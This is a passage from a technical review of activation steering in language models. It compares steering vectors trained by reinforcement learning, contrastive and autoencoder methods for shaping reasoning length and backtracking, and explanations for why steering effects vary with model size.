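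The two models also receive different prompts. The base model and the hybrid get a bare question-and-answer format, while the reasoning-trained model is told to reason step by step. The researchers chose the bare format so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, but the gap therefore includes whatever the instruction alone would have added. The bare format probably understates what the 32B base model can do, because without steering it scores 8 points below the 14B one on GSM8K, and a larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic.

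### Vectors learned by reinforcement learning

Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning avoid the hybrid's main limitation because, after training, the base model needs only the vectors to run. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer in four models and compared the steered models with the same models after reinforcement learning on all their weights. The table shows results for training and test problems from the same collection, with scores averaged over eight answers per question. Each group of three scores lists the unsteered, steered and fully trained model, in that order.

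| Model | GSM8K scores (%) | Gain in points | Share of gap | MATH scores (%) | Gain in points | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.6 / 73.8 / 78.9 | 73.2 | 94% | 1.5 / 51.4 / 44.5 | 49.9 | 116% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 / 79.9 / 86.5 | 50.6 | 88% | 28.7 / 65.3 / 70.4 | 36.5 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 / 70.4 / 76.5 | 69.3 | 92% | 0.8 / 22.1 / 27.4 | 21.3 | 80% |
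| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 / 87.2 / 87.2 | 21.2 | 100% | 32.5 / 50.8 / 52.4 | 18.3 | 92% |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gap in every case. They did better than full training for the 1.5B Qwen model on MATH, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to the small number of trained values, which makes overfitting less likely. Where the vectors fell short on GSM8K, LoRA usually closed most of the remaining gap. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, so it can respond differently to different inputs. For example, it brought the Qwen mathematics model to 85.4%, against 86.5% for full training.

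The gains of around 70 points are much less impressive than they look, because both training and the test give credit only for a correct answer inside a "boxed" marker, the notation that mathematics datasets use for final answers. A base model may work out the right number but score zero because it wrote the number in a sentence. An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow formatting requests, so Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starts at 66%.

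In the hybrid experiment, a language model judged the answers and the base model chose its most likely token at each step. The unsteered Llama base model scored 45.6% on GSM8K, compared with 1.1% under the strict rule, and the 1.5B Qwen model scored 51.9%, compared with 0.6%. Measured from these higher scores, steering gains about 25 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen, close to the 21 points for Llama Instruct. The share of the gap that steering closes falls from 92% to about 80% for Llama, from 94% to about 81% for Qwen, and from 88% to 47% for the Qwen mathematics model, which starts at 74.0% under the looser scoring. On MATH500, the unsteered Llama base model scored 32.3% in the hybrid experiment, ten points more than the steered version scored under the strict rule. These comparisons are approximate because the two experiments differ in prompts and decoding, but they suggest that a large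 part of the training effect was learning to present an answer.

### What greedy decoding and one word can do

The measured gain from steering depends on whether the unsteered model samples each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). Sampling often derails a long calculation in a model without reasoning training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports both scores for two models, averaged over six mathematics tests that range from MATH500 to competition problems. Unsteered Qwen 2.5 Math 7B scored 14.3% with sampling and 24.8% with greedy decoding. When sampling, it scored 42.9% with vectors at every layer and 43.8% after full training. The vectors therefore added 29 points to the sampled score and 18 to the greedy one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.8% with vectors, a gain of 14 points over its sampled score and only 4 over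 its greedy one.

The researchers also trained a single vector at the last layer, where it can directly change only the next token. In the Qwen model, it mostly made the answer begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering raised the average score by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain. The improvement was the same size with greedy decoding, so greedy decoding with "To" in the prompt reaches about 35%. The all-layer vectors reach 42.6% under greedy decoding, about 7 points higher, and full training reaches 46.0%. In the Llama model, the equivalent word was "Step", and its effect was smaller.

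These results mean that comparing a steered model with an unprompted base model that samples its outputs exaggerates how much ability only steering could have brought out. The learned vectors still have some use, because training found the improvements without anyone having to guess the right word.

### Vectors learned without answers

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) trains the same kind of vectors, one per layer, without an answer key. The model writes 32 to 64 solutions to each problem, and training treats the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer get a reward of +1, and the rest get −1. In a 7B model, the vectors have 100,352 parameters in total.

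The method depends on the model's most common answer usually being right. If the correct answer's probability is ahead of the strongest wrong answer's by Δ, and the model writes G solutions, the chance that the vote picks a wrong answer is at most

(K − 1)·exp(−GΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, a lead of 0.3 and 64 solutions, the limit is about 6%. With a lead of 0.5 it is 0.03%. When the wrong answer is ahead, more solutions make the vote more confidently wrong, and training then reinforces the mistake. All the information about correctness comes from the model itself, so a gain from this method is better evidence of existing ability than a gain from training with answers.

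Vakada and colleagues trained the model on the 500 problems of MATH500 without the answers, then scored it on the same problems. The table also includes majority voting with no training, and training with the answers.

| MATH500 accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Majority vote, no training | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Vectors, trained without answers | 76.7% | 79.5% |
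| Vectors, trained with answers | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| All weights, trained without answers | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| All weights, trained with answers | 87.9% | 85.1% |

Training with the correct answers did not usefully improve the vectors. It improved full training by 11 points in the ordinary model, but that result is hard to interpret because the model was tested on the same problems it had trained on, so some of its 87.9% score may come from memorised answers. In the ordinary model, voting alone gave 27.5 of the 30.8 points that the vectors gained. The vectors mostly taught the model to give, in a single attempt, the answer it would have reached by writing dozens of solutions and voting.

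The more important test used 4,500 other MATH problems not used in training. With the vectors fixed, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for the ordinary model and from 52.5% to 75.4% for the mathematics model. The ordinary model's gain shrank from 30.8 points on the training problems to 24.6 on the new ones, so some of it was specific to those 500 problems. The mathematics model's gain barely changed.

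In an instruction-tuned model, the same method raised scores by 3.8 to 5.9 points on three tests of questions about images. On one of them, part of the gain again came from answer format, because the steered model gave more answers that the scoring program could read.

Three of these experiments include unsteered and steered MATH500 scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, which makes the effect of the baseline easy to see.

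| Experiment | Unsteered | Steered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (vectors trained with answers, sampled output) | 30.0% | 74.1% | 44.1 |
| Vakada and colleagues (vectors trained without answers, greedy decoding) | 45.9% | 76.7% | 30.8 |
| Hybrid with ORZ 7B (greedy decoding, scored by a language model) | 63.9% | 75.7% | 11.8 |

On this test, the steered scores agree to within three points, although the methods are very different. The published gains from steering differ almost entirely because the unsteered scores range over 34 points. The steered scores are near 75%, well below the 87.6% of ORZ 7B, which was trained with RL from the same base model.

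### Moving learned vectors between checkpoints

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also tested whether vectors trained in one version of a model work in another. Each score below is an average over the same six tests. The percentage in brackets is the gain from the transferred vectors divided by the gain from the model's own vectors.

| Model steered | Unsteered | Own vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Maths model's vectors |
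|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 9.0 (38%) | 7.6 (32%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 (94%) | – | 16.6 (31%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, maths | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 (36%) | 16.1 (21%) | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 20.8 (36%) | 30.0 (74%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 (55%) | – | 34.8 (−34%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 14.3 | 42.8 | 23.4 (32%) | 15.8 (5%) | – |
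| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 3.2 (28%) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 3.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 (74%) | – | – |

Most borrowed vectors help, so the directions learned in one version of a model usually remain useful in related versions. The percentages for the 7B instruct model exaggerate small changes because they are relative to the gain from its own vectors, which was only 3.1 points. The −34% is a loss of one point.

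In all three families, the base model's vectors work better in the instruct model than the instruct model's vectors work in the base model. For vectors taken from written instructions, Davidson and colleagues instead found that the tuned model's worked better. The difference may come from which behaviors the vectors need to add. A base model needs vectors that make it work in steps and finish in the required form. An instruct model can largely do this already, so its own vectors don't add these behaviors and are of little use to a base model.

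The Llama result also depends on the prompt format. The instruct model in the table received the plain-text format that suits the base model, and it scored only 3.3 without steering. With a chat template, it scored 11.8 without steering, 26.1 with its own vectors, and 11.7 with the base model's vectors, so the 74% transfer disappeared. For Llama, the base model's vectors seem mainly to have compensated for the instruct model's unfamiliar prompt format.

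Among the Qwen models, the gain from a model's own vectors rose slightly from 1.5B to 7B in the base version (22 to 24 points) and the mathematics version (23 to 28), but fell in the instruct version (10 to 3). The steered 7B base model scored about the same as the unsteered 7B instruct model (36.4 and 35.8), so on these tests the learned vectors raised the base model's score about as much as instruction tuning did.

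None of the four studies steers a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the three that train vectors by reinforcement learning use models of at most 8 billion. Sinii and colleagues say they have not tested larger models, and note that some tasks may need more capacity than steering vectors have. The 32B results all come from the hybrid, so they can't show whether a fixed set of vectors would work as well in a 32B base model running alone.

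## What does steering do to a model already trained to reason?

In models already trained to reason, steering mostly changes how they reason and has little effect on accuracy. It can make them reason for longer or shorter, express more or less doubt, and backtrack (drop one approach and try another) more or less often. On MATH500 and similar problems, four steering methods cut output length by 13% to 41% and changed accuracy by −3 to +4 points. On competition problems, the study with the most samples per question found accuracy losses of 3 to 7 points in every model it tested, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

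### Backtracking: a direction the base model has but does not use

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning-trained model made from it.

1. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. Both models read these same solutions, and the researchers recorded each model's residual stream at layer 10 of 32.
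3. For each model, they averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over all sentences. This gave one vector from the base model and one from the distilled model.
4. They added each vector to each model while it wrote, and counted the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

The window in step 3 usually falls at the start of the sentence before the backtracking sentence, so the vector reflects the model's state before it writes "Wait". Vectors from this window worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself.

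The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

A direction can therefore exist in a model without having the effect it has in a related model. When the base model reads a solution that is about to change course, its activations shift along this direction, so the model represents something relevant, perhaps that the argument has gone wrong. But its later layers do not turn that shift into a change of course. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning seems to have taught the later layers to do so. The opposite happened with vectors taken from written instructions, where the base model could act on a good vector but did not produce one itself.

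The failure in the base model shows only that this contrastive vector was not enough to make it reconsider an answer. A base model did reconsider in the hybrid-model experiment, with vectors trained to bring out particular reasoning steps. Someone who steered only the base model would have found no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the direction was missing.

Several controls support the finding. Adding the average activation, or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, had much less effect on the distilled model. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" at the output, so later layers must contribute to the effect. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though less than the vector did, so some of this behaviour may be a general response to disturbance.

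The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is active in much of the distilled model's ordinary text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. The word count is also a rough measure of backtracking. At the two strongest settings checked, GPT-4o judged only about 48% of the flagged sentences to be backtracking, although the researchers judged about 83% to be genuine. They studied one pair of models and did not measure whether the extra backtracking led to more correct answers.

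### Steering doubt, backtracking and examples

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered several behaviours in three R1-Distill models: Qwen 1.5B, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B. They first compared five distilled models with five models without this reasoning training on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote almost twice as many sentences (27.6 versus 14.4) and used a larger share of them to express uncertainty, backtrack and test ideas on examples, while the other models used a larger share to recall knowledge.

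To build the vectors, the researchers had the distilled models work through 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial puzzles, probability and scientific reasoning. GPT-4o labelled each part of the reasoning by behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. They then scaled the vector to the typical length of the activations at that layer.

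They chose the layer by estimating how much each candidate vector would change the model's next-token probabilities. They left out early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. The layers they chose were in the middle of each model: layers 15 to 18 in the 1.5B model, layer 12 in the 8B model and layers 24 to 29 in the 14B model.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for uncertainty, backtracking and example-testing increased those behaviours in all three models, and subtracting the vectors reduced them. The vectors for most behaviours pointed in clearly different directions, so steering did not simply change how much the models reasoned overall.

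These results concern the models' behaviour, not how well they solve problems. The researchers did not report accuracy, and they capped each response at 1,000 tokens, far fewer than these models typically use on a MATH500 problem.

### Accuracy and length on mathematics

Four methods aim to shorten reasoning without losing correct answers. All contrast hesitant with direct reasoning, but they apply the result differently.

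- SEAL, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, splits the reasoning at blank lines and sorts the pieces by keywords. Pieces with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" count as reflection or a change of approach, and the rest count as carrying out the solution. The vector is the average for the second group minus the average for the first. SEAL adds it at every blank line.
- Manifold steering, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, finds a direction r for overthinking and removes part of it from the stream: h′ = h − α(r·h)r. With α = 0.3, the stream loses 30% of its component along r, at every layer and token.
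- ReBalance, by Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, changes the direction and strength of steering as the model writes. (Li, Patel and colleagues, who steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, are a different group.)
- VERS, by Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, builds its vector by editing written descriptions of the model's activations.

ReBalance measures the model's confidence c in each step as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its most likely tokens. The steering strength is

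α = sign(c − τ) · B · tanh(|c − τ|)

where τ is a high-confidence threshold and B is a factor that depends on how steady the model's confidence has been. For example, with τ = 0.9 and a step at c = 0.7, α is about −0.2B, which pushes the model to commit to its current approach. When confidence rises above τ, the sign changes and the vector pushes the model to explore alternatives.

VERS uses a pair of language models that Vitenko trained on Qwen3 1.7B. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. In one correct solution, Vitenko chose 35 points where the model was about to express doubt. At each point, he replaced the part of the description that predicted what came next with a prediction that the solution would continue. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions.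 To steer larger Qwen3 models, he fitted a linear map between the activations of the small and large models on the same text and used it to convert the vector.

The table shows results on MATH500, except for VERS, which was tested on 400 other problems from the same collection. The figures from all four studies come from sampled answers, even where runs without sampling were also available. Models marked MoE are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 billion in the 30B model and 22 billion in the 235B one).

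| Method | Model | Unsteered accuracy | Change in points | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 79.9% | +1.7 | −26% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 89.7% | +1.6 | −19% |
| | QwQ 32B | 91.1% | +1.4 | −13% |
| Manifold steering | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76.4% | +2.2 | −27% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 88.2% | +0.2 | −41% |
| | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 87.8% | +0.2 | −28% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 92.8% | 0.0 | −41% |
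| ReBalance | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 79.6% | +3.4 | −23% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 89.8% | +2.8 | −22% |
| | Qwen3 14B | 93.8% | +0.2 | −19% |
| | QwQ 32B | 94.8% | +0.4 | −19% |
| VERS | Qwen3 1.7B | 90.2% | −2.1 | −30% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | −0.1 | −32% |
| | Qwen3 30B (MoE) | 99.0% | −0.6 | −30% |
| | Qwen3 235B (MoE) | 99.2% | −0.8 | −35% |

Most of the accuracy changes are too small to distinguish from zero. A change of 0.2 percentage points is one problem out of 500. The larger models already score close to the maximum, so the test can hardly show a gain for them.

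Token savings fall with model size for SEAL but not for manifold steering. They are nearly constant for VERS, partly because Vitenko tuned the strength in each larger model to match the saving in the 1.7B model. The VERS results therefore show that some strength achieves this saving even at 235B, but not that larger models respond equally well to the same strength. His strengths, relative to the norm of the residual stream, were 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5 from the smallest model to the largest.

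### Why the largest reported gain shrank

Chen and colleagues' main results for SEAL, which used greedy decoding, are larger than those in the table. They reported gains on MATH500 of 11.0 points at 1.5B, 3.6 at 7B and 0.6 for QwQ-32B-Preview, which suggests that steering helps small reasoning models a great deal and large ones hardly at all.

Most of the 11 points came from the decoding method. The unsteered 1.5B model scored 67.0% with greedy decoding and 79.9% with sampling, so switching to sampling helped more than steering did. Models without reasoning training scored higher with greedy decoding. Reasoning models probably do worse with it because always taking the most likely token can leave them checking the same step until they run out of tokens. Chen and colleagues note that SEAL prevents these loops. It can therefore help more under greedy decoding, especially in small models.

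Two other groups reran SEAL on MATH500 and found smaller effects. The table gives the change in accuracy in points.

| Who ran SEAL | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, greedy | +11.0 | +3.6 | – | – | +0.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, sampled | +1.7 | +1.6 | – | – | +1.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | +1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Li, Tu and colleagues | −1.0 | +0.8 | – | −0.4 | −2.2 |

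The rows do not all use the same 14B and 32B models. Both groups were also testing SEAL as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. But Vitenko did tune it for Qwen3 1.7B, and on his 400 MATH problems it saved 18.6% of tokens and lost 1.75 points of accuracy.

The evidence for accuracy gains is better on tests where the models have more room to improve. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SEAL raised accuracy by 2.6 points at 1.5B, 6.6 at 7B and 6.6 at 32B with sampling, so the gain did not shrink with model size. But in the two larger models, lowering the output scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" achieved most of that gain without steering, raising accuracy by 4.1 points at 7B and 5.3 at 32B.

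ReBalance raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, by 4.6, 5.6, 6.6 and 4.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The test has only 198 questions, so each gain is between one and two standard errors, though all four are positive. Part of the gain at 1.5B probably came from the steered model finishing more of its answers. The unsteered model scored 17.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and wrote 8,727 tokens on average, so many of its attempts may have ended without a usable answer.

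### What happens on hard problems

On easy problems, much of the checking is redundant. In solutions by Qwen3 1.7B, Vitenko found that the model already had the right answer before 43% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and in 97% of those cases the doubt changed nothing. More of the checks matter on harder problems. On MATH500, which rates problem difficulty from 1 to 5, VERS left accuracy unchanged at level 1 but lowered it by 2.0 points at level 4 and 8.2 points at level 5.

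He then tested 128 competition problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Qwen3 model | 1.7B | 8B | 30B (MoE) | 235B (MoE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered accuracy | 50.0% | 72.7% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| Change in points | −7.0 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |
| Change in tokens | −14% | −11% | −12% | −23% |

The accuracy loss does not shrink reliably as models get larger. The 8B model clearly lost less than the 1.7B one, but the differences for the two largest models are within the margin of error. SEAL also reduced accuracy on these problems, by 4.3 points at 1.7B and 2.1 at 8B, although the 8B loss could be due to chance. High steering strength also made the 1.7B model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers, and the 235B model ran out of tokens in 39% of its answers when Vitenko raised the strength from 1.5 to 2.

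ReBalance seems to contradict this, with gains of up to 10 points on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems. Across all four models on the 2024 and 2025 tests, ReBalance raised the number of correct answers from 109 to 125 out of 240. The improvement is modest and could be partly luck.

The methods also differ in a way that could explain real gains. VERS and SEAL only push the model away from hesitation, while ReBalance can also push a confident model to look at alternatives. When Li, Tu and colleagues replaced this adjustment with a fixed strength on MATH500, pushing towards exploration raised accuracy but lengthened the reasoning, by 147% at the strongest setting for QwQ-32B. Pushing towards commitment shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy.

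*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) is consistent with that trade-off. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the DeepSeek-R1 series of models that match uncertainty, exploration and reflection. It reports that amplifying them raised scores on reasoning tests by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. On easy problems, the length can change without affecting the score. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a contrastive vector from a single pair of long and short solutions lengthened or shortened the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K while accuracy held steady.

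A simple prompt competes well with steering at shortening reasoning. Vitenko told Qwen3 1.7B to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition. On the full GSM8K test, this saved 35% of tokens with almost no change in accuracy, while VERS saved 46% but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On the 322 questions that the model did not solve reliably, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points and VERS did not raise it.

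### Are the gains smaller than in instruction-tuned models?

The accuracy gains in reasoning-trained models look small next to those in instruction-tuned models, but none of these studies compares the two directly. All four methods in the table were tested for accuracy on models in a reasoning mode.

The closest comparison uses two models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, Sinii and colleagues' learned vectors added 21 points to the instruction-tuned version's accuracy, whereas Huang and colleagues' manifold steering raised the distilled version's from 82.7% to 82.8%. This is partly because the distilled model had less room to improve, at most 17 points compared with 34 for the instruction-tuned one. It is more because Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors to produce correct answers, while Huang and colleagues built theirs to save tokens.

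Contrastive and other untrained methods do not always give large gains in instruction-tuned models either. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026), which is unrelated to the manifold steering above, reports gains of about 4 points on HumanEval, a programming test, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a small instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model. These are similar to SEAL's gains on LiveCodeBench. A fairer test would train vectors by reinforcement learning on both the instruction-tuned and the distilled Llama, with the same problems and amount of training.

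### Steering the full DeepSeek-R1

The largest reasoning model in these experiments is the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse autoencoders on it and steered it by strengthening single directions. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (Goodfire, 2025) describes two early observations that the company had not made in models without reasoning training and had not studied systematically.

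The team usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and the team suggests that R1 saw such openings so often in training that it treats them as part of the prompt. The team's evidence is that tokens with unusually large activations, which normally appear at the very start of a response, appeared near the end of this opening instead.

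If this is right, an experimenter who steers a reasoning model only during its first few tokens could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the model responds weakly to steering, when the problem was timing. The methods above mostly avoid this because they steer throughout the reasoning, and VERS starts steering only after the model has written 256 tokens.

The second observation is that, with some directions, R1 returned to its original behaviour as steering strength rose, before it became incoherent. Other models become fixated on the steered concept and then incoherent. In one example, a direction for answering quickly was applied to the question "What is the meaning of life?". Steering worked at strengths from 5 to 7 on a scale that ran to 10, and stronger steering lost the effect. Goodfire suggests that R1 detects the disturbance to its activations and corrects course, much as it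 backtracks on a hard problem. Other researchers have studied recovery from off-topic steering directly in smaller models.

A similar pattern in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a different cause. When Huang and colleagues steered it with an ordinary contrastive vector to shorten its reasoning, the token count fell, levelled off, and then climbed back almost to its unsteered level once the steering strength α passed 1.5. The model was not reasoning normally at that point. Asked which power of 4 equals 8, it wrote a 1 followed by an endless run of zeros. Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the vector. When they kept only the part of the vector along the activations' main directions of variation, the token count kept falling as α increased, although accuracy eventually fell too.

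Goodfire distinguishes R1's return to its original behaviour from the incoherence that follows, so the reversal is probably not the same kind of collapse. But Goodfire's account gives individual examples rather than counts over many prompts, and does not measure accuracy. It also covers only one model, so it cannot show whether these effects come from R1's size, its reasoning training or the particular text DeepSeek trained it on.

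## Why might a larger model respond differently to steering?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The same steering strength may be a weaker push in one model than in another because their activations differ in size. Later layers may compensate for the disturbance. Activations may sit in regions where small changes have no effect, and the edges of those regions may sharpen as models grow. Larger models may also represent more concepts cleanly, which would make them easier to steer. The evidence is strongest for differences in activation size, which can make steering either more or less effective as models grow. In two experiments, larger models recovered from steering or resisted it, but the recovery was found in a single 70B model and the resistance was tested on only three factual questions.

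### A fixed strength is a different push in each model

The residual stream's length varies between models and between layers of the same model. *Deep Noir* (2026) reports lengths from roughly 200 to 800 in the middle layers of models with about 1 billion parameters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports average lengths from about 244 to 391 across three neighbouring layers of a Qwen model.

Suppose an experimenter has a vector of length 50 and two models whose streams have lengths 200 and 800. Suppose also that steering works in both models when the push is between 10% and 40% of the stream's length. Weaker pushes do nothing, and stronger ones make the text incoherent. (These limits are invented.)

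| Strength α | Length of the push | Model A (stream length 200) | Model B (stream length 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25%, works | 6%, too weak |
| 2 | 100 | 50%, incoherent | 12.5%, works |
| 4 | 200 | 100%, incoherent | 25%, works |

The two models respond identically to pushes of the same relative size, but the usable range of α runs from 0.4 to 1.6 in model A and from 1.6 to 6.4 in model B. An experimenter who tests only α = 1 will therefore conclude that only model A can be steered, and one who tests only α = 2 will conclude that only model B can.

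Model size does not predict the direction of this error. Wu, Zhao and Chen write that the norm of the residual stream grows with model size, but in the Qwen3 models they measured, it rose between some sizes and fell between others. Architecture can matter more than size. In *Deep Noir*, the best steering strength for a Gemma model was about five times that for Llama and OLMo models of similar size.

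Raw contrastive vectors partly correct for differences in the length of the residual stream, because their length comes from the same activations they are added to. In the *FearCaut-Qwen* model, the vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, or about a seventh of the stream's length. The correction is only partial because that fraction still varied by a factor of about two in the Qwen3 models. Rescaling every vector to one standard length, as Ali and colleagues did with Llama 2, removes the correction, so the size of the push relative to the stream varies as much as the stream's length does.

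To compare models, researchers usually set steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm, but they still have to choose the fractions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *FearCaut-Qwen* argues against the unit itself, because a strength of 1 would be about seven times larger than any contrast in its data. That is a good reason to include small fractions, but the unit still makes models comparable.

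If activation size were the whole explanation, models of every size would respond alike to steering at the same fraction of their activation size. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Wu, Zhao and Chen kept their contrast measure fixed and varied the unit of strength and the method for choosing the layer and strength. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend with model size. The raw vector at a fixed setting gave a slope of only +0.22 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.02 to +0.62), so raw units alone did not produce the rise they had seen earlier. The test was also weak, with only three prompts per concept and an interval of −2.87 to +4.05 for the fully corrected version.

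Matching lengths also leaves some differences between methods unexplained. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared ordinary steering with a version that returns the stream to its original length after each push. Restoring the length did not remove the trade-off between a stronger steering effect and text quality. The angle by which steering turned the stream mattered more than the change in its length.

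### Later layers may compensate

Language models can partly make up for damage to their own computations, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer's output was removed while a model recalled facts, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could teach it to keep backups. The paper also found that late layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely next token. These layers might also dampen the effect of a steering vector that makes one word much more likely.

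Researchers measure self-repair by comparing how much an attention head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 2.0 but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies this measure to single heads in Pythia 1B over a million tokens of text and finds partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers. Some of these heads are in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate, so part of the effect probably comes from the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream.

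If self-repair weakens steering, a vector should lose more of its effect when more layers follow it. This is consistent with Ali and colleagues' guess that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector.

Self-repair is a doubtful explanation for a trend with model size, for two reasons. First, the repair experiments remove something the model normally computes, and may compute in several places, whereas steering adds something new. A backup for a missing part would not necessarily cancel an addition. Second, self-repair appears across model sizes and families, but that does not mean it grows with size. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one layer's output affected only a few later layers, so a deeper model would not necessarily compensate more.

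One experiment suggests that later layers pass a steering vector on. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) injected vectors at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and compared the residual stream at the last layer with its unsteered value. A single linear map predicted the direction of the change for held-out concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.79, so the later layers had rotated the change in a regular way. Cosine similarity ignores length, so those layers could also have shrunk it. A better test of the explanation would measure how much of the vector remains after each later layer in several sizes of one model family.

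### Small changes may have no effect

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak et al., 2024) measured how a model's output changes as its activations move gradually from one prompt's values to another's.

1. They ran the model on two prompts and recorded the stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call these streams A and B.
2. They ran the first prompt again and replaced its stream with a mixture, A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t between 0 and 1.
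3. For each value, they measured how far the final output had moved from the first prompt's normal output.

When the prompts were unrelated, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. When the prompts had nearly the same meaning, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly, which suggests that both prompts were in the same region.

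They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The jump was steeper in the larger models of both families. It also became steeper during training, and in untrained models the change was nearly linear.

Sharper regions would make a larger model respond very little to steering at low strengths and then change abruptly at higher ones. For example, moving the residual stream 30% of the way towards another region might change a small model's output by a quarter of the full difference and a large model's by almost nothing. At 60% of the way, the large model's output might have changed almost completely. An experimenter who tried only a few strengths could therefore miss the useful ones.

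There is little evidence yet that this happens in steering. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters, and the main tests changed the residual stream after the first layer, whereas most steering is applied in the middle of the model. At layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B, the jump was still there but smoother. The path in this experiment also ended at activations from a real prompt, whereas a steering vector can push the stream somewhere that no prompt would. Janiak and colleagues report similar patterns in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

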